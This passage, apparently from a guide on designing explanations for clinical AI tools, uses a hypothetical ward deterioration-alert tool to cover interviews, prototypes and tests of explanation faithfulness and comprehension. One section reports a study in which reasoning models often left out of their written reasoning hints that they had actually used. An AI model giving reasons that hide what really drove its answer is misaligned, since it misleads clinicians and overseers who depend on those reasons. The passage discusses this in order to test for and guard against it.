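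A dozen interviews may be enough if the participants do similar work. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany and heard nothing substantially new after the thirteenth. But 12 of the 15 were cardiologists and only two were nurses, so the study provides little evidence of what nurses need. For the ward tool, it would be reasonable to interview about twelve nurses and twelve doctors. A small project could start with six of each and continue until no new questions come up.

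A script for the ward tool might run as follows, and would take about 40 minutes:

1. Think of a recent patient on your ward who got worse, or who you feared would. What happened, starting from the first thing you noticed?
2. What did you check next, and what did you expect to find?
3. Whom did you call, and what did they ask you?
4. How long did you have before you needed to decide?
5. (Show an alert for a 46-year-old woman with a predicted risk of 0.32, and no reasons.) What would you do now?
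6. What, if anything, would you want to know first?
7. (Show the SHAP line for the same patient.) Tell me in your own words what this means. What, if anything, would you now do differently?
8. How could this alert be wrong, and how would you find out?
9. When would you not look at an explanation at all?

The SHAP line comes late in the script because people who have seen one explanation tend to ask for a better version of it. The script also has participants put the line into their own words, since most people will say yes to "Is that clear?"

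### Focus groups

Focus groups are better than interviews at revealing conflicts between clinicians who care for the same patient. For example, a nurse may want a reason she can repeat to a doctor over the phone, while the doctor wants the raw blood results. They may only discover this difference when they are in the same room.

Focus groups are a poor way to find out whether people can read a chart, because anyone who is lost can keep quiet. Hierarchy is also a problem, so starting with a separate group for each profession and bringing them together later is safer. The review by Van Dort and colleagues includes three hospital studies that relied largely on focus groups, with 15, 21 and 22 participants. Three or four groups of five or six people would give a similar total.

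### Think-aloud sessions

In a think-aloud session, a clinician says what they are thinking while working through a case. Sivaraman and colleagues held such sessions with 25 doctors who were training as specialists. Each doctor worked through four difficult sepsis cases based on real records, three with some kind of AI information and one without.

For one patient, every version of the AI screen mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these screens, 12 considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. One doctor who saw the AI screen said the idea might not have come up otherwise. An interview about explanations would probably have missed this, because simply seeing the option on the screen influenced the doctors. The study doesn't show that diuretics were the right choice, and six doctors are too few for a precise comparison.

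Thinking aloud can also show which facts clinicians use to interpret a prediction. In HIV care, Wu and colleagues found that staff relied on two familiar measurements, the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 cells, which the virus attacks. Designers can then put both next to the predicted risk.

Having to think aloud probably makes participants more deliberate than they would be on a ward, and nobody interrupts them in a study session. Eight to ten participants should expose the worst problems with a single screen, but comparing several screens takes more people. Even with 25 doctors, Sivaraman and colleagues had only five or six decisions for each combination of screen and case.

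### Card exercises

Clinicians may not know what they could ask about a model. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians first asked in general terms where the training data came from. After seeing a sample report on a model, they asked how the training patients were spread across disease stages and who had been left out.

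Cards can prompt people in the same way. Each card has one question, such as "What data did the tool not have?", and the clinician sorts the cards into questions they need answered before acting, questions that can wait and questions they would never ask. *Questioning the AI* (2020) has a list of questions that could be used, though it tried the list out with industry designers rather than clinicians.

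A fixed set of cards can also narrow the discussion. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) applied that list with people using an AI system and repeatedly found needs that were not on it. The team should therefore include blank cards and repeat the exercise once there is a prototype. Sorting takes perhaps 15 minutes, so interviewees can do it at the end of their interviews. Ten people per profession would give a rough order of priority, but not reliable percentages.

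### Scenarios with deliberately wrong predictions

If every example is correct, clinicians will mostly ask for information that confirms it. A team can find out what would help them catch errors by preparing five or six cases and making some of the predictions wrong. For the ward tool, these might include:

- a false alert for a woman who has just had a seizure
- a low risk for a man who is bleeding internally, but whose heart medication keeps his pulse normal
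- a high risk calculated from another patient's lactate result

After each case, the researcher reveals the error and asks the doctor what would have helped them notice it. The answer may have little to do with the model. A doctor might have spotted the wrong lactate value if the screen had shown the time of the blood test, or might have distrusted the low risk estimate if the screen had included a note that the tool ignores medication.

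Participants should know beforehand that some predictions are wrong, but not which ones. That warning makes them more suspicious than they would be on a normal shift, so the exercise cannot measure how often staff would follow bad advice. Eight to ten people are enough to collect ideas for what the tool should show, but measuring error rates takes a larger experiment.

### What clinicians have asked for

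The review by Van Dort and colleagues (May 2026) is the broadest summary for hospitals, drawing 338 findings from 16 studies. Ten studies tested early prototypes, and only four looked at tools already in use. In nine studies, staff wanted explanations so they could check the output. For example, dietitians using a malnutrition score looked at the contributing factors when they doubted the score.

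Staff in eight studies wanted information they could act on. One participant asked for "modifiable things" and pointed out that nobody can do anything about a history of hypertension. Most of the tools could not meet this reasonable request. Van Dort and colleagues note that developers had mostly not designed the models or explanations for this use.

In four studies, participants had trouble with SHAP plots or values. One complained of "too many dots in the plot", and another said "I am not a mathematician". Staff generally preferred:

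- a short summary, with more detail on request
- simple bar charts or line graphs, with the largest contributions first and related factors together
- colour to show the level of risk
- whole-number percentages, since a figure like 58.6% suggests a precision that the evidence may not support

They also wanted patient data next to the explanation, but this can cause confusion. In one study, doctors wrongly assumed that a severity score took into account the vital signs on the screen, when the tool had calculated it from the chest X-ray alone.

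The review's search ended on 15 June 2024, and none of the 16 tools used a language model to write its explanations. The review's advice to avoid paragraphs for critical data may still be right, but it needs testing again. Van Dort and colleagues did not weight the studies by quality and describe their design recommendations as preliminary. Staff in five studies raised concerns about their autonomy.

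Clinicians may well like SHAP if it is drawn simply and someone shows them how to read it. In the German cardiovascular study, 12 of the 15 participants ranked a SHAP chart first among three explanations. This seems to contradict the finding on SHAP, but the chart was a simple set of coloured bars, and Haas and colleagues had briefly explained how to read each explanation. Even then, several participants were unsure about the axis labels or units until someone clarified them.

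The participants' misreadings are probably more useful to a designer than their rankings. One of the other explanations was a table of three counterfactuals, each showing how different blood results would lower the predicted risk. Six participants at first mistook the three rows for one patient's measurements over time. A cardiologist warned that the table might prompt someone to give a transfusion just to raise the patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong treatment.

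### Experience and conflicting explanations

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian critical care about a tool much like the ward tool. It predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. They conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians are first deciding whether to trust a tool, and matter less as clinicians gain experience with it.

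That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers interviewed each person once, and none of the 14 reported having used AI-driven decision support, so the decline over time is largely what participants expected to happen. In discussing when explanations are needed, six mentioned the case's complexity and only two mentioned the clinician's experience.

The study also tested how participants responded to conflicting explanations. For each of two patients, they saw the top three factors according to each of two methods. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top, while the second left it out. The conflict did not bother participants much, as most treated an alert as a reason to go and look at the patient whatever factors were listed. Three warned, however, that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

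However, every prediction in these scenarios was correct, so the study cannot show whether clinicians would notice two explanations disagreeing about a false alert. That disagreement might be one of the few signs on the screen that the alert is wrong. Clinicians also have more reason to care whether an explanation is accurate when they are using it to dismiss an alert than when they are going to the bedside anyway.

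### What clinicians and developers each want to know

In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (November 2026), Mingels and colleagues reanalyzed their 16 Dutch interviews, without adding participants, to compare the clinicians with the AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know what to do with an output, where the tool's limits lie and how much weight to give it against their own judgment. The AI experts put more emphasis on performance metrics and the model's technical settings.

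One example is the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the original study, clinicians said it meant little without context and asked for figures tied to a decision, such as the number of false positives at a given threshold. Some experts agreed that developers prioritize a high AUC over clinical usefulness. One expert suspected that most doctors think the figure applies equally to every patient, even though a model can predict much better for some groups than others.

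The reanalysis also describes clinicians experimenting with tools to learn how they behave. One said they would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction changed. The doctor is trying to account for the patient's fitness, which the model has no input for. But the result is a prediction for a different patient, and may be no more accurate than the first. Workarounds like this show that clinicians need to know which facts the tool ignores.

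### Recording needs as questions

"Nurses want transparency" gives a designer nothing to build. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, propose recording needs as the questions users ask, and then using those questions to choose techniques and to evaluate the design. For the ward tool, the record might look like this:

| Question | Who asks, and when | What they do with the answer | How the team knows |
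|---|---|---|---|
| Why this patient? | Night nurse with eleven other patients and under a minute to spare | Goes now or finishes the drug round | Observed on four of six shifts |
| Why now? | Ward doctor, on the phone | Judges whether the patient has changed since the last review | Observed on three shifts; nine of twelve doctors raised it |
| What can I change? | Junior doctor at the bedside | Chooses the next test or treatment | Interviews only |
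| When is it wrong? | Senior doctor, before agreeing to use the tool; nurses, after a false alert | Decides when to discount an alert | Wrong-prediction scenarios |

The second column matters because the same person can need different things at different times. Van Dort and colleagues report that staff in a children's intensive care unit said they had no time for extensive interaction with a tool. The same staff might happily spend half an hour on its limitations during training. Experience can also either reduce or increase the need for explanation. Explanations may help junior doctors more at the bedside, but in one study in the review, people who knew more about predictive models wanted more information about how the tool worked.

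Writing down the exact question also shows what the answer has to compare. Answering "Why this patient?" means comparing her with the others on the ward, while "Why now?" requires comparing her with herself a few hours ago. The SHAP line compares her prediction with the model's average, so it does not quite answer either question. A cardiologist in the German study similarly said that a risk of 83% alone meant little, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

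### Common mistakes

Leading questions are easy to write. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects items from published questionnaires, including the statement "CORONET helps me in making safe clinical decisions on patient management". Clinicians can disagree, but the wording encourages them to agree. Haas and colleagues asked to what extent an explanation improved understanding, which assumes that it did, though they also asked what was unhelpful in optional follow-up questions. "What effect, if any, did this have on your decision?" is more neutral. It also helps if the interviewer did not build the tool, because people are reluctant to criticise a tool in front of its maker. One of the two interviewers in the German study had worked on the prototype.

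People who volunteer for these studies are often keen on AI. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, and eight took part. All eight had already come across AI tools at work, and Mingels and colleagues warn that their findings may mainly reflect the views of enthusiasts. The Kenyan researchers reduced this problem by choosing eight clinics that included both heavy and light users of the tool, then selecting 42 staff at random within them. A hospital can sample from its staff list in the same way if it gives people time off the ward to take part.

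Clinicians asked about a hypothetical tool can only guess how they would respond to a real one. In the German study, each participant saw one patient, and the model behind the explanations was built on data from only 118 patients and was not fit for clinical use. That is good enough for finding out whether people can read a chart, but it can't show how they would feel about a tool that alerts them dozens of times a week. A clinician quoted by Van Dort and colleagues had given up on an earlier tool because of its false alarms, and said that "you only really discover that when you work with it".

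The most serious mistake is to assume that an explanation helps clinicians because they like it. In the German study, 12 of the 15 participants said something positive about how the counterfactual table affected their trust in the predictions. Six of the 15 had at first misread the table, including at least three of those 12. A clinician who misreads it on a night shift may have nobody around to correct them.

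## Turning needs into explanations and prototypes

A recorded question limits which explanations will work. For example, a ward doctor on the phone asks "Why now?" about the 46-year-old woman with a predicted risk of 0.32. The answer has to compare her current state with her state at the last review. Suppose that at that review, at 10 pm, her lactate was 1.5 mmol/L and everything else was the same as now, giving a predicted risk of 0.14. The screen could then show: "Risk 32%, up from 14% at 10 pm. Lactate 4.1, up from 1.5. Breathing rate unchanged." This differs from the SHAP line only in the starting point of the comparison, but the hospital now has to store earlier predictions.

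The table treats other questions in the same way.

| Clinician's question | Explanation | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this patient? | The inputs that contribute most | Several rounds of work on the display | Staff read contributions as causes |
| Why now? | Change in risk and inputs since the last review | Storing earlier predictions | A first lactate result looks like a sudden rise |
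| What speaks against it? | Inputs that lower the risk, beside those that raise it | Space on the screen | Staff find it cluttered and ask the team to remove it |
| What would have changed the prediction? | Counterfactual | A clinician must rule out impossible changes, such as a younger age | Staff treat the altered value as a treatment target |
| What happened to similar patients? | Past cases with their outcomes | Access to records, and a decision on what "similar" means | The cases differ in something the model lacks, such as a seizure |
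| How sure is the tool? | A range, or words such as "fairly sure" | Often a new or altered model | Staff take a confident model for a correct one |
| When is it wrong? | Its record on similar patients | Validation on local patients, repeated as care changes | The group is too small for a reliable figure |
| What should I do next? | The ward's own procedure for that level of risk | Clinicians must agree on the procedure | Staff think the model chose the action |

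The right explanation also depends on who is asking. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match SHAP and LIME to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to auditors, patients and the doctors who use a tool. This fits hospital staff's complaints about SHAP plots. But the matches are based on reasoning about people's roles, and counterfactuals confused several clinicians in the German cardiovascular study, so a team still has to test its chosen explanation with the people who will use it.

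### Choosing what to show

Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, turned this kind of matching into reusable design patterns. Each pattern states a problem ("the user needs to know X") and gives an example screen, with a rationale where the design choice was not obvious. The team began with 20 kinds of information from the literature. Six Dutch paediatricians read about a fictitious seven-year-old with signs of ADHD. They then rated how much they would want each kind of information from a decision support system, once for when it agreed with their diagnosis and once for when it did not.

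Every kind of information got the top rating from at least one paediatrician, so the ratings ruled nothing out. The team designed screens for all 20 kinds, combining them into 12 patterns. Asking each paediatrician to choose only five kinds for a screen would probably have produced a more useful ranking, because they would have had to leave some out.

All six rated seven kinds of explanation highly, whether or not the system agreed with them. They wanted to know what information the system had used, the evidence for and against its diagnosis, and which other diagnoses were possible. They also wanted to know how certain it was, what would make it more certain, and how well it had done on similar cases.

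The team planned to show certainty as a probability, but found that people could read 50% as a random guess, or think a lower figure meant another diagnosis was more likely. It switched to a five-point scale in words. The same paediatricians then rated the 12 screens in a printed booklet. They understood most of them, but one could not follow the counterfactual screen, and another could not follow the table of the system's right and wrong diagnoses, even though all six rated that table as important or very important. The paediatricians' part was to rate screens that other people had drawn, with no working system behind them.

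### Three versions of the ward tool

A team can test many design choices before it connects the screen to a model. For example, six nurses and four doctors could try three versions of the ward tool's alert.

The designer draws the first version on phone-sized paper, with a bar for each of the twelve inputs, and hands out pens. The nurses cross out nine bars. A doctor writes in the lactate from the last review, and a nurse asks when the blood sample was taken. Redrawing the screen takes ten minutes, and people tend to criticise a sketch more freely than something that looks finished.

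The second version is a clickable mock-up on a phone, with invented patients. Participants have one minute per alert, and a researcher keeps interrupting them. Nobody opens the "details" page, where the designer had put the time of the blood sample, so the team moves it next to the lactate result. The doctors ask for a button that recommends treatment. The team declines because the model predicts deterioration and contains nothing about treatment effects. It adds a link to the ward's sepsis procedure instead, and records the request and the refusal in the decision log.

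For the third version, the team runs the working model on last month's records and picks 40 alerts, some of them false, and ten patients who deteriorated without an alert. Many of these real patients lack the tidy reasons that the invented patients had. In 13 of the 40 alerts, the three remaining bars make up less than half of the total contributions, so staff ask for a fourth bar labelled "everything else". In nine alerts the lactate is more than six hours old, and the designer greys it out. The tool explains only its alerts, so the ten missed patients have no explanation. The nurses ask to look up any patient's score, which is a bigger change to the tool than any of their earlier requests.

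A Montreal team went through similar stages with a tool that uses chest X-rays to estimate a COVID-19 patient's chance of needing intensive care, as Shulha describes in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2024). Seven physicians helped choose the tool from three proposals. They rejected a proposal to screen for infection using free-text notes, which they considered unreliable, and another for long COVID, which they thought was still too poorly defined.

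Two of the seven then commented on a static mock-up. The designers had given the X-ray the most prominent place, but the physicians said doctors look at the patient's clinical details first, so the team reversed the order. The physicians also asked for a way to turn the heat map on and off so they could compare it with the X-ray underneath.

Five physicians tried the working version on three cases. They liked it, but made the mistake, described earlier, of assuming that the other patient data on the screen was used to calculate the severity score, despite pop-up notes to the contrary. Making the clinical details more prominent, as the physicians had asked, may have encouraged this.

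### How much to explain, and when

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, describe a system that predicts a patient's next diagnoses from past ones. Their first prototype showed the patient's whole history on one screen as dots, with diagnosis codes down the side, and coloured the dots that mattered to the prediction.

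The team tested it online and analysed answers from 11 doctors, 26 nurses and four other healthcare staff. Each person estimated two patients' chances of a heart attack before and after seeing the system's suggestion, which came with an explanation for only one patient. The team measured how far people moved towards the suggestion, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Someone who went from 40% to 60% when the system suggested 100% would score 0.33.

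The median was 0.33 with an explanation and 0.12 without. Yet people did not report significantly more trust or confidence with the explanation, and many complained of too much information and confusing codes. They may not have noticed the explanation's influence. Every suggestion in the study was correct, so the result does not show whether the explanation would also have drawn people towards bad advice.

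The redesign reveals information in steps. A doctor first sees a list of patients with their risks, and can click to see a patient's details, then a one-sentence explanation in plain language. Further clicks show the relevant diagnoses on a timeline and then the full history, where the codes appear only on hover. Participants had also asked how reliable the suggestions were, but the model did not estimate its uncertainty, so the team could not show this.

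Ten members of the project's own team judged the new screen more usable, but this is weak evidence because they had no medical background. Staff supplied comments and the team decided what to do with them. The team calls this co-design, but it is consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation. The team left staff out of developing the explanation method because it considered the work too technical.

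Jacobs, He and colleagues, in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (2021), went further and removed explanations of individual predictions from their design for a tool to help primary care clinicians choose antidepressants. Ten clinicians saw early mock-ups in 30-minute video sessions. The mock-ups included one score for the chance that a patient would stop treatment early and another for the chance that the patient would stay on the same drug for at least three months. Charts showed which codes in the patient's record had contributed to each score.

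Participants found the charts unnecessary, and one said the features felt "a little random". They had no time at each appointment to decide whether to trust the tool, so they wanted to decide once, based on trials and colleagues' experience. Some also worried that a high score for staying on a drug could lead them to neglect a patient who was suffering from side effects at home.

The team replaced the charts with a link to a page on how it had validated the model. For patients at high risk of stopping treatment, the new version suggested steps that clinicians had proposed, such as an earlier follow-up. Clinicians could also add or remove symptoms and see how the recommended drugs changed.

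Eight clinicians tried this version, four of them for the second time. When the model gave a patient who seemed ordinary to them a high risk of stopping treatment, they now did want to know why. Jacobs and colleagues therefore proposed, but had not built, on-demand explanations of how and why a recommendation departs from clinical guidelines. These would suit short appointments, but clinicians will mostly ask for them when a prediction is surprising. If a clinician makes the same mistake as the model, nothing will prompt them to check the prediction.

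Clinicians also wanted to use the tool with patients. Some imagined showing the patient two drugs and their side effects on the screen, and one asked for a printable handout. Jacobs and colleagues recommend designing such tools for both clinicians and patients. No patients took part in either study, so it is not clear what they would want to see.

A prototype can also avoid having to explain a recommendation by not making one. Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Complementarity*, built a prototype for thyroid disease in which the doctor first enters a diagnosis. It then shows similar cases with that diagnosis, counterexamples in which slightly different values would point to another diagnosis, and a chart of the features for and against. The doctor can accept the diagnosis or try another. The project involved eight people, including two clinicians, but only one of them,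 an endocrinologist, tried the prototype, in a 90-minute online session. He wanted the main thyroid hormone test listed straight after age and sex, and suggested showing three examples by default for a healthy thyroid and five for suspected disease. These changes are sensible, but another endocrinologist might have asked for different ones.

More recently, Sivaraman and colleagues tested which parts of a screen affect doctors' thinking. For think-aloud sessions, they built seven working screens from eight kinds of information about sepsis patients and refined them with the help of one sepsis expert. A list of a patient's unusual features visibly affected the doctors who saw it, but a list of typical features did not. For one patient, the list of unusual features flagged an old heart valve problem. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further signs, concluded that the problem had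 resolved, and felt able to give more fluid.

The study doesn't show that more fluid was the right choice, and five doctors is a very small sample. But a display of the largest contributions will often repeat what a doctor has already noticed, so it would be worth trying a display for the ward tool that shows what is unusual about the patient instead.

### Readable explanations and faithful ones

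A complete explanation of a complicated model would be as hard to follow as the model, so designers have to leave things out. The plain sentences in Panigutti and colleagues' redesign show what can be lost. Their software fits a small decision tree to imitate how the model treats records similar to one patient's, then translates the tree's rule into words. The software gives each past diagnosis a signal of 0.5 if the diagnosis appears at the last visit, plus 0.25 if it appears at the one before, and so on.

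One rule behind a predicted heart attack required the signal for a previous artery-widening procedure to be above 0.3125. The software loosened this to 0.25 or more, which it could express as "diagnosed at least once in the last two visits". The patient on the screen had the code at both visits, so the sentence was true of him. But a patient with the code only at the visit before last has a signal of exactly 0.25, and so fits the sentence without meeting the rule. A doctor who relied on the sentence would get a slightly wrong idea of how the system works.

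That is a small loss for a large gain in readability. The loss is more serious when a change that participants request for clarity removes signs of error. In the Montreal project, LIME divided each X-ray into patches and showed how much each one raised or lowered the severity score. Patches with high scores did not look diseased, and the ones that lowered the score cluttered the picture. The full map confused the people who tested it. Physicians liked the team's revised map, which hid every patch that lowered the score and kept only the most important of the others, up to 90% of the final score.

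They could no longer see that parts of the image had lowered the score. A high-scoring patch over healthy lung may also be a useful warning that the explanation is poor or that the model uses something irrelevant, such as a label on the film. The team also adjusted LIME's settings so that its simple model fitted the real model's output as closely as possible, which is a better criterion than whether the map looks right. But Shulha acknowledges that the team does not know how well the explanation fits the prediction.

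The ward tool could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that for another patient the contributions are:

0.12 (base) + 0.22 (lactate) + 0.12 (breathing rate) − 0.08 (pulse) − 0.06 (oxygen) = 0.32

If nurses find the minus signs confusing and the designer removes them, a doctor sees two strong reasons for the alert and none against it. The normal pulse and oxygen might have made her wonder whether the lactate was a mistake. The paediatricians in Schoonderwoerd and colleagues' study all said they wanted contradicting evidence, but people can ask for it and still call it clutter when they see it. The designer could replace the minus signs with a short line reading "Lowering the risk: normal pulse, normal oxygen". Before removing anything, the team should test both versions on cases with wrong predictions to see whether people still catch the errors.

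Similar cases can also mislead doctors when the cases are invented. Rubegni and colleagues generated theirs with software that slightly alters the patient's record while keeping the model's classification the same. These cases show only how the model would classify an invented patient, but doctors would naturally take them for real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Labelling them as invented or using real cases with known outcomes would help.

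### Removing an input to test an explanation

If an explanation ranks an input highly, removing that input should move the prediction. To remove lactate, the team replaces the patient's value with values from many other patients and averages the resulting predictions. For the 46-year-old woman, this gives:

| Input removed | SHAP contribution | Prediction without it | Change from 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
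| Lactate | +0.15 | 0.14 | −0.18 |
| Breathing rate | +0.08 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Age | −0.03 | 0.35 | +0.03 |
| Pulse | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

The order matches, so the explanation passes the test. The amounts differ because removing either lactate or breathing rate loses the whole 0.06 that the two add together, whereas SHAP assigns half to each. If the explanation had listed pulse as the main reason, it would have failed, since removing pulse changes nothing.

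The team needs to test the explanations on more than one patient. It might take 200 past alerts, remove the top-ranked input from each, and compare the average change in the model's output with the change from removing a random input. An average change of 0.12 against 0.03 for a random input would suggest that the ranking follows the model, while 0.04 against 0.03 would mean the ranking is hardly better than chance. The team should test the reasons as they appear on the finished screen, because shortening and rewording SHAP's output can introduce errors.

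Correlated inputs complicate the test. If a patient's blood is also acidic, the model may use both the acidity and the lactate, yet still predict a high risk when only the lactate is removed. Removing both together helps avoid this problem. Replacing values can also create unrealistic patients, such as one with failing circulation and a normal lactate, for whom the model's predictions may be unreliable. Drawing the replacement values from otherwise similar patients is safer.

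### Can an explanation vouch for one decision?

Passing the removal test shows that lactate affected the prediction, but not that it should have. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that post-hoc explanations cannot assure a doctor that an individual decision is right. The explanation is an approximation, and the doctor cannot tell whether it holds for her patient. Even with an accurate heat map, she has to guess what the model found in the highlighted area, and she will tend to assume it was what she would have looked for. They conclude that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead of treating explanations as a safeguard.

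The philosopher Alex John London, whom Rubegni and colleagues quote, argues that doctors often only partly understand why a treatment works, so carefully testing whether it works matters more than understanding why.

One reply is to use a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same as the model. A score sheet avoids this problem because the nurse can see the whole calculation. For a tool like the ward tool, which uses a few dozen measurements at most, the team should at least build a readable model and compare its accuracy before choosing something more complicated. Readable models are much harder to build for X-rays. A score sheet that doesn't account for seizures would also give the woman a high score, though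 it would be easier to see why.

Another reply is to show validation results beside the prediction, which is close to what Jacobs and colleagues' clinicians wanted. The ward tool might also show: "Of the last 200 patients with a risk of 30 to 35% in this hospital, 62 deteriorated." This helps the doctor judge how seriously to take the alert. But she can't tell from it whether this patient will deteriorate, so validation results can't confirm a single decision either. Rubegni and colleagues add that a model's accuracy may change once it is in use, and that accurate advice does not guarantee accurate decisions.

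Ghassemi and colleagues themselves accept that explanations can help to audit a model over many cases. Suppose the team runs SHAP on 5,000 past predictions and finds that having a lactate result at all raises the predicted risk, even when the result is normal. Doctors order the test when they are worried, so the model has partly learned to detect their worry. The explanation of a single prediction would not have revealed this. The team can confirm it independently of SHAP by refitting the model without information on whether the test was done.

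The critique is convincing against treating an explanation as proof that a prediction is right, but less so against using it as a lead to follow up, as in the seizure example. The second use requires the explanation to be faithful, and the removal test can check whether explanations usually are.

### Reasons written by a language model

A team that wants explanations in sentences has three main options. It can fill in a template, have a language model rewrite the output of a method such as SHAP, or have a language model produce both the prediction and the reasons. Each successive option gives more flexible text but is harder to check.

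A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so the reasons it gives need not match what produced the prediction. If it puts the ward tool's numbers into words, it may add that the lactate and fast breathing "suggest sepsis". That is medically reasonable, but the ward model contains no concept of sepsis. If the language model also makes the prediction, the reasons it gives may leave out something that influenced the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions. In cases where the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, so a team needs to test the one it plans to use.

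Several checks need only past records and some patience:

- Compare every input, value and direction in the text with the SHAP output, and count the texts that contain anything extra or wrong.
- Change the lactate to a normal value and run the case again. If the text named lactate as the main reason but the prediction barely moves, the text was unfaithful.
- Add a line to the notes such as "day consultant suspects sepsis". If the prediction rises and the text doesn't mention the remark, the text has left out a real influence.
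- Give the language model a false prediction, such as 0.72 for a healthy patient, and ask it to explain. If the result is as persuasive as usual, a persuasive text says little about whether a prediction is right.
- Run the same case ten times and see whether the reasons change.

A text can pass these checks and still be unfaithful. Even if a sample of 200 texts contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5% (the upper 95% confidence limit, estimated by dividing three by the number of cases). On a ward with 20 alerts a day, that would be about two wrong explanations a week.

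For the ward tool, a template is probably better than a language model. A template can produce "Risk 32%, up from 14% at 10 pm. Main reason: lactate 4.1, up from 1.5", and a programmer can test every version of the sentence. A language model is more useful when the prediction depends on free-text notes, which a template cannot summarise. The screen should then link each reason to its source passage in the notes. A nurse can check that the passage exists and supports the explanation, but not whether it drove the prediction.

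## Testing understanding and trust

An explanation can describe the model accurately and still mislead a clinician who misreads it. To test understanding, a team needs to ask questions with right and wrong answers. Many teams instead ask people whether the explanation is clear, which shows only how clear it seemed to them.

### Questions with right answers

One test is to have clinicians predict the tool's output. The ward tool's team might show 20 clinicians eight past patients with their predicted risks, and give half of the clinicians the explanations too. Everyone then gets ten new patients, without risks or explanations, and predicts which would set off an alert. A clinician who guesses will get five right on average and has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more. If the clinicians who saw explanations average 7.5 and the others average 6, they probably learned something about the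 model from the explanations.

The comparison group is necessary because doctors can often predict a tool's output from medical knowledge alone, such as a high risk for a patient in shock. So the ten patients should include some whose risk the tool and a sensible doctor would judge differently, such as the woman who has just had a seizure and the man whose heart medication hides his bleeding. A doctor who answers "no alert" for the woman has judged her condition correctly but failed to predict that the tool would raise an alert.

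Another test is to plant errors in the explanations. For example, the team could copy one patient's explanation onto another's screen, so that it cites a lactate of 4.1 when the result beside it is 1.2. Most screens should stay intact so that the team can tell careful readers from people who object to everything. If four of twelve screens contain an error, a nurse who flags all twelve will catch every error but might not be reading at all, whereas one who flags three of the four and only one of the eight intact screens is reading carefully.

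To test whether clinicians know what the tool leaves out, the team can also give them a list of ten facts about a patient, such as her lactate, age, seizure and medication, and ask which ones the tool used. This question would have revealed the mistake of the Montreal doctors who thought the X-ray severity score included the vital signs on the screen. The team can also ask how far the patient's risk would fall if someone lowered her lactate. The SHAP line doesn't show this, and a doctor who answers "15 points" has mistaken lactate's contribution to the prediction for its effect on the patient's risk.

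These tests show what people can work out in a quiet room, which may be more than they would notice on a night shift.

### Published comprehension tests

Published tests are often less demanding. In the ventilation study, Jung and colleagues had already narrowed 17 kinds of explanation to five by asking future users which they preferred. Four physicians, and later four nurses, looked at mock-ups and answered questions as a group. One question was which measurement had an importance of 80% for the recommendation, and another was where to click to see more measurements.

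Both groups answered all the factual questions correctly and could read the 80% off the importance chart, but they did not know what to do about it. One physician wrote of the chart, "Importance is not clear. Which consequences should be drawn?", and the nurses suspected that nobody would use it in daily work.

As in any focus group, participants who were confused could keep quiet. The mock-ups also used invented data with no model behind them, so nobody could try to predict a model's output. That was reasonable for early feedback on a layout, but a later version needs a harder test that each person takes alone.

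*Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* measured patients' understanding separately from their opinions. Each of 54 participants answered 11 factual questions, and 98.1% of the answers were correct. Participants rated clarity 4.58 out of 5 on average, but preferred the AI's explanation to the original in only 70% of responses. When nearly every answer is correct, the test can't distinguish a good explanation from a slightly better one. A team can avoid this by trying its questions on a few colleagues and replacing the ones that everybody gets right.

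When people rate how clear an explanation is, their ratings may also reflect whether they agree with it. In the Australian interviews about critical care alerts, Rahman and colleagues found that seven of the 14 clinicians wanted explanations that fitted their own mental model. A senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". If a model relied on something irrelevant, an explanation that accurately showed this would not fit the doctor's mental model and might get a low rating, even though this is when the doctor would most need to see it.

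### Usability scales

The best-known usability questionnaire, the System Usability Scale, has ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex".

To calculate the score, the team subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtracts each even-numbered answer from 5, adds up the results and multiplies by 2.5. A nurse who gives every favourable statement a 4 and every unfavourable one a 2 scores the tool at 75 out of 100. If she gives every statement a 4, the score is 50, so people who agree with everything do not inflate the result much.

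The average score across many products is about 68. With only eight participants, a score can easily be a dozen points too high or too low. The statements also concern the whole system, so a fast, tidy screen could score 80 even if its explanation were false.

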